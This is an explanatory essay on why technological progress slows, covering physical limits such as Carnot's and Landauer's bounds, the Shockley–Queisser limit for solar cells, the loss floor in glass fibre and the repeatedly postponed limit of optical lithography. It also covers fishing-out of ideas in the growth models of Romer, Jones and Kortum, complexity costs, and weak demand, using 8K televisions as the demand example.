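# Why technological progress slows: physical limits, exhausted ideas, complexity and demand

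## What it means for progress to slow

Technological progress is improvement in what a tool, machine or method can do, or a fall in what it costs to do the same thing. Engineers measure it differently for each technology, using figures such as the number of transistors on a chip, the corn harvested from an acre, or the share of electricity that a motor turns into motion. When improvement on such a measure slows, four explanations are common. The technology may be close to a physical limit. The easy ideas may be used up. The system may have become so complicated that every change now costs more. Or buyers may be content with what they have. People often confuse these explanations, partly because "slowing" can refer to three different observations.

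### Level, growth rate and research productivity

Sometimes the level of performance flattens. The record efficiency for a large synchronous electric motor, the kind that drives heavy industrial plant, stood at 99.05% from 2017 until the engineering company ABB reached 99.13% eight years later. On a chart of efficiency that is a flat line. (On a chart of waste it is not quite so flat. The energy lost fell from 0.95% of the motor's intake to 0.87%, a cut of about a twelfth, so even the plainest kind of slowing depends on what one chooses to plot.)

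Sometimes the level keeps rising and only the yearly growth rate falls. If a machine's performance improves by ten units every year, it grows 10% when it goes from 100 to 110, but only 5% when it goes from 200 to 210. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds this pattern in total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If the American figure is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at the start, half as much after 40 years, when the level had doubled, and around 1% after 60. An economist would see a slowdown that needs explaining if they had expected steady percentage growth, but not if they had expected equal yearly steps.

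The remaining possibility is a fall in research productivity, the improvement per unit of research effort. It is the hardest of the three to notice because it can go on for decades while performance grows at a steady rate. Suppose a technology improves by 7% a year, which doubles its performance about every ten years, and the number of researchers working on it also doubles every ten years.

| Year | Performance | Researchers | Growth per year | Growth per year, per 100 researchers | Units gained per year, per 100 researchers |
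|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 7% | 7% | 7 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 7% | 3.5% | 7 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 7% | 1.75% | 7 |
| 30 | 800 | 800 | 7% | 0.875% | 7 |

A customer would notice nothing wrong here, but the firm's finance director would see that the same 7% now takes eight times the staff. Computer chips are the best-known real case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year for nearly half a century, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold.

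The last column of the table is included as a warning about how productivity is measured. Measured in units, each group of 100 researchers achieves exactly as much in year 30 as in year 0. Productivity has fallen only because growth is counted in percentages. The essay *Draft for comment* illustrates this with a sales team. Five people each close $1 million of sales in one year, and ten people each close $1 million the next. Sales have doubled and nobody has become worse at selling. But a manager who divided the growth rate of sales by the size of the team would conclude that productivity was falling, and the head of sales would call the definition nonsense.

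Economists still use the ratio of percentage growth to researchers because it lets them test an assumption in many of their growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A fall in research productivity, measured this way, therefore doesn't prove that scientists have run out of ideas.

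### The growth identity

One line of arithmetic connects the growth rate to the work behind it:

**growth rate = research effort × research productivity**

Research effort is the amount of work that goes into improving a technology. The simplest way to measure it is to count researchers. When only budgets are known, economists divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on laboratory equipment.

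The equation is an identity, true by definition, because research productivity is calculated by dividing growth by effort rather than measured directly. The equation therefore explains nothing until we know why effort or research productivity changed. *Draft for comment* calls research productivity a residual, the quantity left over after the division, and cautions that it may not be a single thing.

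Progress can continue while research productivity falls if research effort keeps rising to offset the decline, as in the table. But if productivity falls by 7% a year and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves in about ten years. Growth can also fall without any drop in research productivity. If half of the 800 researchers in year 30 were dismissed, growth would drop from 7% to 3.5%, even though those who remained achieved as much as before.

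Physical limits, the exhaustion of easy ideas and rising complexity all lower the research productivity term in the identity, because a given amount of work achieves less. Shrinking demand mainly lowers the effort term, because people will pay for less work.

That sorting is approximate, because the two factors affect each other. When results become expensive, funders may give up, and the fall in productivity then causes a fall in effort. Growth in effort may also lower productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have dropped so quickly because effort grew so quickly and the industry used up its opportunities sooner.

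Weak demand can also look like a fall in research productivity. An essay in Asterisk imagines plant breeders who keep producing better seeds while farmers keep sowing the old ones, because they don't know about the new varieties or are wary of the risk. Farm yields stagnate while research spending grows, so research productivity calculated from those yields collapses, even though the breeders are doing as well as ever. This kind of error is a real risk, since *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising.

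### Four causes

A *physical bound* is a maximum set by the laws of nature, which no design can exceed. As a technology approaches one, the same research achieves less because less improvement remains possible. An electric motor, for example, cannot deliver more energy than it takes in. The record efficiency is 99.13%, so the *headroom*, meaning the distance between present performance and the limit, is 0.87 percentage points. Progress is slow here even though customers would pay for further gains. By ABB's figures, the steel plant that ordered the record motor will save about $5.9 million in electricity over 25 years compared with the standard design, which is 98.64% efficient, and will earn back the extra cost in just over three months. A *design-specific limit*, by contrast, applies only to one material or architecture, and engineers can get past it by changing the design.

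*Fishing-out* is the fall in research productivity that happens because researchers find the easier ideas first. The name compares a field of research to a pond in which the remaining fish are harder to catch. Productivity can fall this way even when researchers are as capable and hard-working as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes fishing-out as the most obvious explanation for the fall in research productivity. That explanation could still be wrong, and fishing-out is hard to distinguish from several other things that make research less productive.

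*Complexity cost* is the extra work that each improvement needs because the parts of a system interact, or because there is more to learn and check. Making a new idea fit may take more work even if the idea is no harder to think of than earlier ones. In a school timetable, for example, the first class can go anywhere, but adding the last may mean moving a dozen others, each with its own teacher and room. Researchers' careers show the effect of having more to learn. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. Jones argued that people now need more training before they can add anything new.

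*Shrinking demand* is a fall in what buyers, funders or rules will reward. It reduces research effort or the use people make of its results, even when better designs are easy to achieve. For example, an 8K television has four times as many pixels as a 4K one, but most viewers cannot see the difference. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a display on rails towards and away from 18 observers and recorded the finest detail each could make out. The average limit for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree of vision, well above the usual assumption of 60. They calculate that 8K still brings little benefit to anyone sitting further away than 1.3 times the height of the screen, which is less than a metre and a half for an 85-inch set.

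Sales were accordingly low, and an industry analyst cited by Gizmodo counted only 1.6 million 8K televisions sold between 2015 and 2024. TCL and Sony left the market, and the panel maker LG Display has put its 8K panels on hold. TechRadar's *LG reportedly stops making 8K OLED panels* attributes this retreat to high prices, a lack of films to watch and the limits of eyesight. LG Display did not cite technical difficulty, and its representative said, in remarks reprinted by the technology site Stuff, that the company's "technical readiness is already complete". The natural limit of human eyesight acts through demand, because it restricts how much anyone benefits from a sharper screen. It does not physically prevent screens from getting sharper.

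### The S-curve

Charts of a technology's performance often resemble a stretched letter S: a slow rise, then a fast one, then a levelling off. The usual mathematical form of this S-curve is the logistic, in which

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *P*/*K*)

Here *P* is present performance, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate when performance is tiny compared with the ceiling. Suppose *r* is 20% a year and *K* is 1,000 units. At 10 units, performance grows by almost 20% a year, or about two units. At 500 it grows by only 10%, but that is 50 units a year, the largest annual gain anywhere on the curve. At 900 it grows by 2%, or 18 units. The percentage growth rate therefore falls from the start, long before the curve visibly flattens, and has already halved by the time annual gains are largest.

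Any of the four causes, not just physical limits, can set *K*, the level at which an S-curve flattens. A chart of record motor efficiency levels off just below 100% because energy is conserved. A chart of the sharpest television on sale may level off at 4K because shoppers declined to pay for more. The two charts could have identical shapes, so fitting a curve to either would estimate the ceiling without identifying its cause.

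A field can keep advancing after one of its technologies levels off. A reader who commented on *Draft for comment* pointed out that technological forecasters model successive technologies as overlapping S-curves, with one levelling off while its replacement is still climbing. On that view, progress slows more because researchers stay too long with old ideas than because they run out of new ones.

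### Why the cause matters

The four causes of slowing progress lead to different forecasts of what would happen if a smarter designer arrived. A smarter designer is a person, team or AI that tries more candidate designs, knows more fields, or judges designs better before trying them.

Designers can improve a technology only up to its physical limit. A perfect motor, for example, would deliver about 0.9% more mechanical energy from the same electricity than the most efficient motor on record.

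With fishing-out the prospects are better, though the faster growth may not last. If fishing-out is what lowered research productivity by year 30 of the table, and the designer then makes each researcher ten times as effective, growth jumps from 7% to 70% a year. If each researcher keeps adding the same number of units a year and nobody hires more researchers, performance is eight times as high ten years later, but growth is back below 9% because the same yearly gain is being added to a much larger base.

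When complexity slows progress, a designer who learns quickly and keeps track of thousands of interacting parts could remove much of the extra work if it consists of study and calculation. Cleverness helps less if the work consists of building and testing things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research involves physical experiments and tinkering as well as thought.

A better design may change nothing once demand has gone. LG Display already has an 8K panel that it sees no market for. Making the panel much cheaper might revive some interest, but making it sharper would not.

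Economists now have the same disagreement about AI and the economy as a whole. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if low gains per researcher are the main constraint on productivity growth, then adding a vast number of artificial researchers is the right remedy. If the main constraint is something else, such as getting inventions from the laboratory into use, the extra researchers could produce many inventions but little growth.

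## Physical bounds and the limits of particular designs

A physical bound is one of the most certain things a forecaster can know about a technology's future. But most of the things engineers call "limits" are less permanent.

Solar cells show the difference between a physical bound and the limit of a particular design. The most efficient cell yet made with a single light-absorbing material uses gallium arsenide and turns 29.1% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, which is the limit of present practice. A flawless gallium arsenide cell would reach 33.2%. This limit is design-specific, since a cell that combines two materials can exceed it. The physical bound is about 95% and depends on the temperature of the Sun. The record cell is therefore close to its design-specific limit, with 4 percentage points of headroom, but far from the physical bound, with 66.

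### Bounds on heat, computation and signals

A heat engine, such as the steam turbine in a power station, takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the share it can turn into work has a ceiling, and that the ceiling depends only on the two temperatures. In modern form:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *C*/*H*

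Here *H* and *C* are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin, which means degrees Celsius plus 273.

The ceiling follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and the entropy carried by heat equals the amount of heat divided by the temperature at which it flows. If an engine draws 900 joules from a source at 900 K, the source loses 1 unit of entropy, so the engine must deliver at least 1 unit to the cold side. With the cold side at 300 K, that takes at least 300 joules of heat, which leaves at most 600 joules, or two-thirds of the input, for work. This limit depends only on the two temperatures, so better machinery cannot raise it.

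Designers have some control over the temperatures in Carnot's formula. A power station with steam at 600 °C, cooled by a river at 20 °C, can never exceed 66% efficiency. If its turbine could withstand 1,500 °C, the limit would rise to 83%. So Carnot's formula is a physical bound, but the 66% figure depends on the turbine's materials. The 95% limit for solar power comes from the same formula, using the surface temperatures of the Sun (about 5,800 K) and the Earth (about 300 K).

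A heat pump is a heat engine in reverse. It uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one, and the second law sets the most heat it can deliver per unit of work:

maximum heat per unit of work = *H*/(*H* − *C*)

A heat pump warming a room to 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside can deliver at most 293/10, or about 29, units of heat for each unit of work. Heat pumps in use deliver about 4.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, applied the second law to computers. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it is certainly a 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, and the surroundings have to gain at least as much in the form of heat:

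minimum heat per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

*T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so a machine working at the bound could erase about 350 billion billion bits a second on one watt. Present chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per bit.

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit if the heat must end up at room temperature. Erasure at 3 K takes only a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but by Carnot's reasoning a refrigerator needs at least 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which brings the minimum total back to the original amount. A computer in deep space could avoid this extra work by releasing its heat directly into the cold. Landauer's bound applies to erasing bits, not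 to computing as such, so a "reversible" computer, which avoids erasure by keeping enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the bound. Engineers have so far built only early versions.

The speed of light is the simplest of these bounds. No signal can travel faster than 299,792 kilometres per second, so every kilometre takes at least 3.3 microseconds. Light moves more slowly through glass, and *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) reports a delay of about 4.9 microseconds per kilometre in ordinary optical fibre. A message between London and New York, which are about 5,570 kilometres apart, takes at least 18.6 milliseconds, and would take 27.3 milliseconds through a perfectly direct glass fibre. Laying a second cable doubles the amount of data that can cross each second but does not make the first bit arrive sooner.

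### How headroom depends on the measure

How much room a motor has left to improve depends on whether its user cares about output or waste. Replacing a motor that is 90% efficient with one that is 99% efficient raises the work done by 100 units of electricity from 90 units to 99, a gain of a tenth, and cuts the waste from 10 units to 1. The owner of a pumping station, who pays for electricity to move water, has made a modest gain and has almost nothing left to gain. An engineer who has to keep the motor cool inside a sealed casing now has a tenth as much heat to remove, and would get another tenfold reduction at 99.9%. Waste can keep falling by factors of ten indefinitely without reaching zero.

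Heat pumps have far more room to improve on the measure that customers pay for. Going from 4 units of heat per unit of electricity to 29 would cut the electricity needed for the same warmth by 86%. But the bound of 29 assumes that heat passes between air at 10 °C and a room at 20 °C, while the fluid inside a real heat pump has to be colder than the outdoor air to absorb heat and hotter than the room to release it. If the fluid runs between 0 °C and 40 °C, the second law limits the ratio to 313/40, or about 8, so a machine that achieves 4 is already halfway to the limit for its fluid temperatures. Most of the remaining improvement would come from larger radiators and heat exchangers, which would let the fluid work across a smaller temperature gap but cost money and take up space. The bound also applies only to moving heat, and better insulation reduces the heat a house needs.

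A list of examples is therefore weak evidence about technology in general. Motors and transformers make engineering look nearly complete, but equally accurate figures for heat pumps and computer chips would support the opposite conclusion.

### Solar cells with one material and with two

The 33% ceiling on single-material solar cells comes from a calculation that William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser published in 1961. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon can free an electron in a semiconductor only if its energy exceeds a threshold called the band gap. In silicon the threshold is 1.1 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). An infrared photon of 1.0 electronvolts passes straight through. A blue photon of 2.8 electronvolts frees one electron, but that electron keeps only about 1.1 and loses the other 1.7 as heat. A material with a lower threshold would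 absorb more photons but lose more of each one's energy as heat, and one with a higher threshold would do the reverse. The best compromise converts about 33% of the energy in ordinary sunlight at ground level into electricity.

Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, set out the five assumptions behind this result:

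1. The cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron.
3. The freed electron cools to the temperature of the cell.
4. If it falls back before the cell can use it, it does so only by emitting light.
5. The contacts collect electrons perfectly.

Real cells usually fall short of these assumptions because their contacts have some resistance and many electrons fall back without emitting light. In the comparison by Guillemoles and colleagues, the best gallium arsenide cell reached 88% of its limit and the best silicon cell 81%. But a design can also gain efficiency by breaking an assumption. If one energetic photon freed two electrons, for example, the cell would waste less of the photon's energy. The name "Shockley–Queisser limit" therefore makes sense only for cells that fit the model, as Guillemoles and colleagues stress.

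Even for a single material, a solar cell's maximum efficiency depends on how the light arrives. Markvart (2019), in *Ideal Solar Cell Efficiencies*, criticised Guillemoles and colleagues for discussing only ordinary, unconcentrated sunlight. Sunlight comes from a small disc in the sky, while a cell emits faint light in all directions, and this mismatch lowers the cell's voltage by 0.28 volts. Guillemoles and colleagues had attributed most of that loss to the work of moving charges to the contacts. Markvart's argument is stronger, since Shockley and Queisser's curves show the loss disappearing under the strongest possible concentration, about 46,000 times normal sunlight. The cause of the loss matters in practice because a lens can recover an optical loss.

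The most common way past the ceiling is to stack two materials in a tandem cell. *Characterizing Fill Factor Limitations in Perovskite-Silicon Tandem Solar Cells* (2026) describes stacking as arguably the most straightforward route. The material with the higher band gap goes on top. In current designs this is usually a perovskite, a type of crystal that is cheap to deposit in thin layers, and the material underneath is silicon. If the perovskite has a band gap of 1.7 electronvolts, the blue photon now yields about 1.7 electronvolts instead of 1.1. A 1.4-electronvolt infrared photon is too weak for the top layer, but it passes through to the silicon, which can use it. The Shockley–Queisser calculation still applies to each layer for the light it receives, but the overall ceiling is higher because the original one assumed a single band gap.

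| Cell | Record efficiency | Ceiling for the design | Headroom, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% | 33.0% | 4.9 |
| Perovskite | 28.0% | about 32% | about 4 |
| Gallium arsenide | 29.1% | 33.2% | 4.1 |
| Perovskite on silicon | 35.5% | about 45% | about 10 |

The silicon and perovskite records come from pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), which reports on the twice-yearly tables that researchers treat as the official list. The gallium arsenide figure has stood since October 2018, according to *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025). Silicon has less room to improve than the table suggests, because some of its electrons always fall back without emitting light, even in a perfect crystal. With that loss included, the usual estimate of silicon's maximum efficiency is about 29.4%.

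The Chinese manufacturer LONGi holds the tandem record. Ojha (2026), in *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, traces the company's progress from 33.9% in November 2023, which was already above the limit for any single material in ordinary sunlight. Laboratories often set such records on tiny cells, like the 0.05-square-centimetre perovskite cell in the table, but LONGi has also reached 34.3% on a tandem cell of 261 square centimetres, a commercial size. Complete panels are less efficient. The best large tandem panel in the 2026 tables converts 29.4% of sunlight, against 26.4% for the best silicon one.

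Adding more layers to a solar cell raises its maximum possible efficiency further. Green and colleagues list a five-layer cell at 38.8%, and the German institute Fraunhofer ISE reached 47.6% in 2022 with four layers under concentrated sunlight. In theory, a cell with unlimited layers could reach 86.8% under very strongly concentrated sunlight. But each layer adds cost, and manufacturers of ordinary panels have so far kept to silicon.

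### Light through glass and light through air

Optical fibre had a limit that looked even firmer, because it barely moved for forty years. Fibre loses some of the light travelling along it, and engineers measure this loss in decibels per kilometre, where every 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power. The best solid glass fibre lost 0.154 decibels per kilometre in 1985 and 0.1396 in 2024.

Glass loses light through scattering and absorption. Tiny random variations in density, frozen in when the glass set, scatter light in all directions. This Rayleigh scattering weakens with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength cuts it sixteenfold. But at long wavelengths the glass starts to absorb infrared light. The combined loss is lowest near 1,550 nanometres, at about 0.14 decibels per kilometre. Refining the glass removes impurities but not the scattering, which comes from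 the structure of glass itself.

Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues got past this limit by sending light through a hollow core instead of solid glass, as they reported in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Nature Photonics, 2025). The core is about 0.029 millimetres across, and the fibre loses 0.091 decibels per kilometre. The improvement is small over one kilometre, where about 98% of the light survives instead of 97%, but it compounds with distance. Over 100 km, about 12% survives, compared with 4% in glass.

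An ordinary fibre traps light because its core bends light more strongly than the glass around it, so light striking the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back. This cannot work in a hollow fibre, because air bends light less than glass does. The Southampton group therefore surrounded the hollow core with glass membranes about 500 nanometres thick. Light reflects from both the front and the back surface of each membrane. At some wavelengths the two reflections reinforce each other and send the light back into the core, while at others they cancel and the light leaks out. "It's a bit like a soap bubble," the group's leader, Francesco Poletti, told Physics World (*New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission*, 2025). A bubble's thin film produces its colours in the same way. The membranes form five sets of three tubes, one inside another, and the inner tubes catch light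 that gets through the outer ones.

Such small losses are hard to measure. On the group's first fibre, which was 4.12 km long, different methods gave anything from 0.055 to 0.11 decibels per kilometre. So they made a 15 km fibre, sent in pulses of light and tracked the echoes, which gave 0.095. To check that figure, they measured the light coming through, cut off a length of fibre and measured again. Four such tests gave an average of 0.091. A separate team had meanwhile made a similar fibre with losses of 0.1 to 0.13. Saber and Jiang still advise caution, because the records come from individual fibres of modest length and leave out narrow bands of wavelengths that gas trapped in the core absorbs. These limits don't put the main result in doubt, since even the higher of the two readings on the long fibre is well below 0.14.

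The new design also loses light. Some leaks through the membranes, some scatters from their rough surfaces, and slight bends in the fibre cause further loss. Widening the core reduces leakage and scattering but increases the bending loss, unless the fibre is also made thicker and stiffer. The group's model predicts a loss of 0.018 decibels per kilometre for a fibre with a 50-micrometre core. Nobody has made such a fibre, and it would start to leak light if bent to a radius below 16 cm, compared with about 4 cm for the present one. According to Physics World, mass-producing thousands of kilometres of the existing design at low cost is still a hurdle.

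Saber and Jiang, who work at Huawei, use the change from glass to hollow fibre to sort the rules of network design into those that came from glass and those that come from communication itself. The limit on how much power a fibre can usefully carry comes from glass, which distorts strong signals, and so does the usual choice of wavelength. In hollow fibre, noise still builds up with distance, and the Shannon limit, the highest error-free data rate for a given bandwidth and level of noise, is unchanged. Delay falls to 3.3 microseconds per kilometre, which is the physical bound to within rounding. This one change has therefore achieved nearly all the possible reduction in delay, while it may have made further reductions in signal loss possible.

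### The repeatedly postponed end of optical lithography

The fibre engineers knew that their limit was a property of glass, but makers of chip-printing equipment in the late 1970s mistook a similar limit for a fundamental physical one. Optical lithography prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. The pattern that forms in the resist guides the later steps. Finer patterns make better chips, but light cannot form an image much finer than its own wavelength. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and by 1977 experts were predicting that they would soon replace light.

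Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a study that appeared as a journal article the following year, traced where those predictions came from. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every commercial development project between 1962 and 1986. The forecasters relied on the Rayleigh criterion, a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / *NA*

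*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and *k*₁ sums up the quality of the resist and the process. The experts assumed that a wavelength below about 240 nanometres would be impractical, that *NA* could not rise above about 0.167 and that *k*₁ was about 1. Together these give 1.44 micrometres. The formula was correct, but all three numbers described practice at the time.

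The figure for the lens is the most revealing. Widening a lens sharpens the image but also shrinks the depth of focus, the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / *NA*²

Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / *NA*², and the smallest feature is wavelength / *NA*. Setting the first equal to three times the second cancels the wavelength and gives an *NA* of 0.5/3, or 0.167. The supposed optical limit therefore came from a customer requirement. As chipmakers learned to position their wafers more carefully, they accepted a ratio of about one to one, which allowed an *NA* of 0.5.

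Two other beliefs had made 0.167 seem reliable. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and that design could hardly go beyond 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which could exceed it, arrived in 1978. Experts also thought there was little left to discover about lens-making, until Nikon and Canon entered the business and made a series of breakthroughs. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control brought *k*₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the wavelength held at 240 nanometres, these changes altered the predicted limit as follows:

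| What changed | *NA* | *k*₁ | Smallest feature, in micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger glass lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| A less demanding focus requirement | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resist and process control | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit fell by a factor of six without any change in the wavelength, the one term that everyone had thought decisive.

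When Henderson wrote, the experts put the new limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, 2002) reported that by December 2002 optical machines, now using laser light, were routinely printing narrower lines than that. Griff Resor recalled in a trade magazine an industry plan from just four years earlier, under which optical lithography had about six more years before another technology would have to print features of 0.10 micrometres. That plan "didn't last long" either.

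The rivals did have finer resolution. Pease, a pioneer of electron-beam methods, notes that researchers had drawn features of 10 nanometres with electrons by about 1963, and that the later electron-beam and X-ray programmes cost many millions of dollars without displacing light. By Henderson's account, IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays. A lens shrinks the image of an optical mask, so the mask can be five times as large as the pattern it prints. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the pattern, which made it fragile and hard to produce accurately. Both rivals were also slower than optical printing, which kept improving and could soon print the features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres that the first X-ray machines aimed at.

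For closely packed lines printed in a single exposure, *k*₁ has a physical lower bound of 0.25, because below that the lens captures too little of the light to form the pattern. Engineers still managed to print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which raised *NA* to 1.35, well above the maximum of 1 in air. With 193-nanometre laser light, the bound is then about 36 nanometres, and chipmakers went below that by printing a pattern in several interleaved exposures. Extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, one of the successors on the old industry plans, finally reached mass production around 2019. Chipmakers still print many of the less demanding layers with 193-nanometre light.

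One case cannot support Henderson's general conclusion that any limit worked out from the internal logic of a product is likely to mislead. Lithography attracted study because it kept improving for surprisingly long, and a technology that levelled off on schedule would have been less interesting to study. The predicted floor for solid glass fibre also came from the internal logic of the product, and it held for four decades. It is safer, and more useful to a forecaster, to conclude only that the formula in a claimed limit may be exact while the numbers people put into it just describe what the industry was doing that year.

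### A test for claimed limits

To assess a claimed limit, one can ask which law of nature it rests on, what that law constrains, and which other assumptions a designer could drop. If nobody can name a law, the limit is one of present practice. If the law covers only one material or method, the limit applies only to designs that use it.

| Claimed limit | Law | What the law constrains | What a designer could change |
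|---|---|---|---|
| A motor cannot exceed 100% | Conservation of energy | Work out for energy in | Nothing |
| A heat pump delivers at most 29 units of heat per unit of work | Second law of thermodynamics | Moving heat across a 10 °C difference | How much heat the building needs |
| A computer uses at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit | Second law of thermodynamics | Erasing a bit at room temperature | Whether the computer erases bits |
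| A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds per kilometre | Relativity | Sending information over a distance | How far apart sender and receiver are |
| A solar cell cannot exceed 33% | Thermodynamics of absorbing and emitting light | One band gap in ordinary sunlight | The number of materials, the concentration of light |
| Fibre loses at least 0.14 decibels per kilometre | Rayleigh scattering and infrared absorption | Light passing through silica glass | What the light passes through |
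| Light cannot print features below 1.44 micrometres | Diffraction | Image size for a given wavelength, lens and process | The wavelength, lens, focus requirement and resist |

The last question is the hardest. Finding an assumption that someone could drop proves that a limit is design-specific, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the limit is physical. The lithography experts of 1977 would not have found one, because they had worked with the same mirrors and focus requirement for so long that neither looked like an assumption.

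The test also doesn't show when a limit will be overcome. The idea of sending signals through a hollow guide is older than glass fibre. In the mid-twentieth century, Bell Labs built hollow metal pipes that carried radio waves with a loss of 0.5 decibels per kilometre, but dropped them in the 1970s because they were too awkward and expensive to install. Research on hollow glass fibres began in the 1990s, and for most of the next two decades they lost far more light than solid ones. Someone who applied the test to glass fibre in 1995 would have classified its limit correctly, but would have had to wait thirty years to see it overcome.

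## How easy ideas run out

Computer chips became harder to improve while they were still far from Landauer's bound. The usual explanation for this kind of slowdown is fishing-out, in which people find the easy ideas first and leave the harder ones. Economists describe it in two ways. One is an equation for the growth of knowledge, in which a single number sets how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The other is a model of search, in which people try designs at random and keep the best.

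### Romer's equation and Jones's correction

The equation began in an optimistic form. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, assumed that

new ideas per year = δ × *R* × *A*

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, which Romer counts as the number of designs invented so far. *R* is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that effort is. Because *A* appears on the right-hand side, researchers produce more when more is already known. Romer argues that an engineer today gets more done than one with the same schooling a century ago, because other people have since solved a hundred years' worth of design problems.

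Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of δ × *R*. A fixed number of researchers therefore keeps knowledge growing at a fixed percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer admitted that unbounded growth follows from the choice of formula and is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". The formula made the algebra easier, and he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

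Jones (1995) did see a problem. (This is Charles Jones, a co-author of Bloom's, and not the Ben Jones who studied the ages of inventors.) The number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially, yet economic growth rates had stayed flat. In a companion paper Jones therefore changed the power to which *A* is raised. In the notation that Fort and colleagues use, the new equation is

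d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R* × *A*^(1−β)

The left-hand side is again the number of new ideas per year. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *R* × δ/*A*^β. As in the growth identity, this is effort times research productivity, but when β (beta) is above zero, productivity falls as the stock of ideas grows. If β is zero, the equation is the same as Romer's.

The table shows what different values of β imply. In the last two columns, research effort is fixed and the stock starts at 100 ideas, with 7 new ones a year.

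| β | New ideas per researcher, when *A* doubles | Percentage growth per researcher, when *A* doubles | Years for *A* to go from 100 to 200 | Years from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | double | unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | rise by 41% | falls by 29% | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | unchanged | halves | 14 | 29 |
| 2 | halve | falls by three-quarters | 21 | 86 |

When β is 1, each researcher adds the same number of ideas every year, like the sales team whose members each close $1 million. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more ideas than earlier researchers did, but percentage growth still slows. Each researcher finds fewer ideas only when β is above 1. Jones reserves the phrase "fishing out" for this last case, which is a stricter usage than most people's. Klüppel and Knott report in *Are ideas being fished out?* that American firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock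 is larger. This counts against a β above 1, but it is compatible with a β of 0.5 and therefore with slowing percentage growth. Estimates of β differ widely between fields, and economists dispute what the estimates measure.

The stock of ideas has no ceiling at any value of β, though growth can become very slow. With β at 2 and a fixed research staff, the third doubling takes about 340 years. Growth can stay steady if research effort grows β times as fast as the stock of ideas, so with β at 2, the research staff must grow at 4% a year to keep the stock growing at 2%.

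### Keeping the best of many tries

Jones's equation describes a decline but doesn't explain it. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) offers an explanation. In this model, researchers draw designs at random from a fixed range of possibilities, and a design is useful only if it beats the best one so far, so each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Suppose a team has tested 99 glues and is about to test another. If all 100 come from the same range of possibilities, each is equally likely to be the strongest, so the new glue has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record. In general, trial *n* has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record, regardless of how strong glues can get. The expected number of records in *n* trials is the sum of these chances, which is close to ln *n* + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. On average, the first thousand trials yield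 about 7.5 records, and the next 999,000 yield about 7 more.

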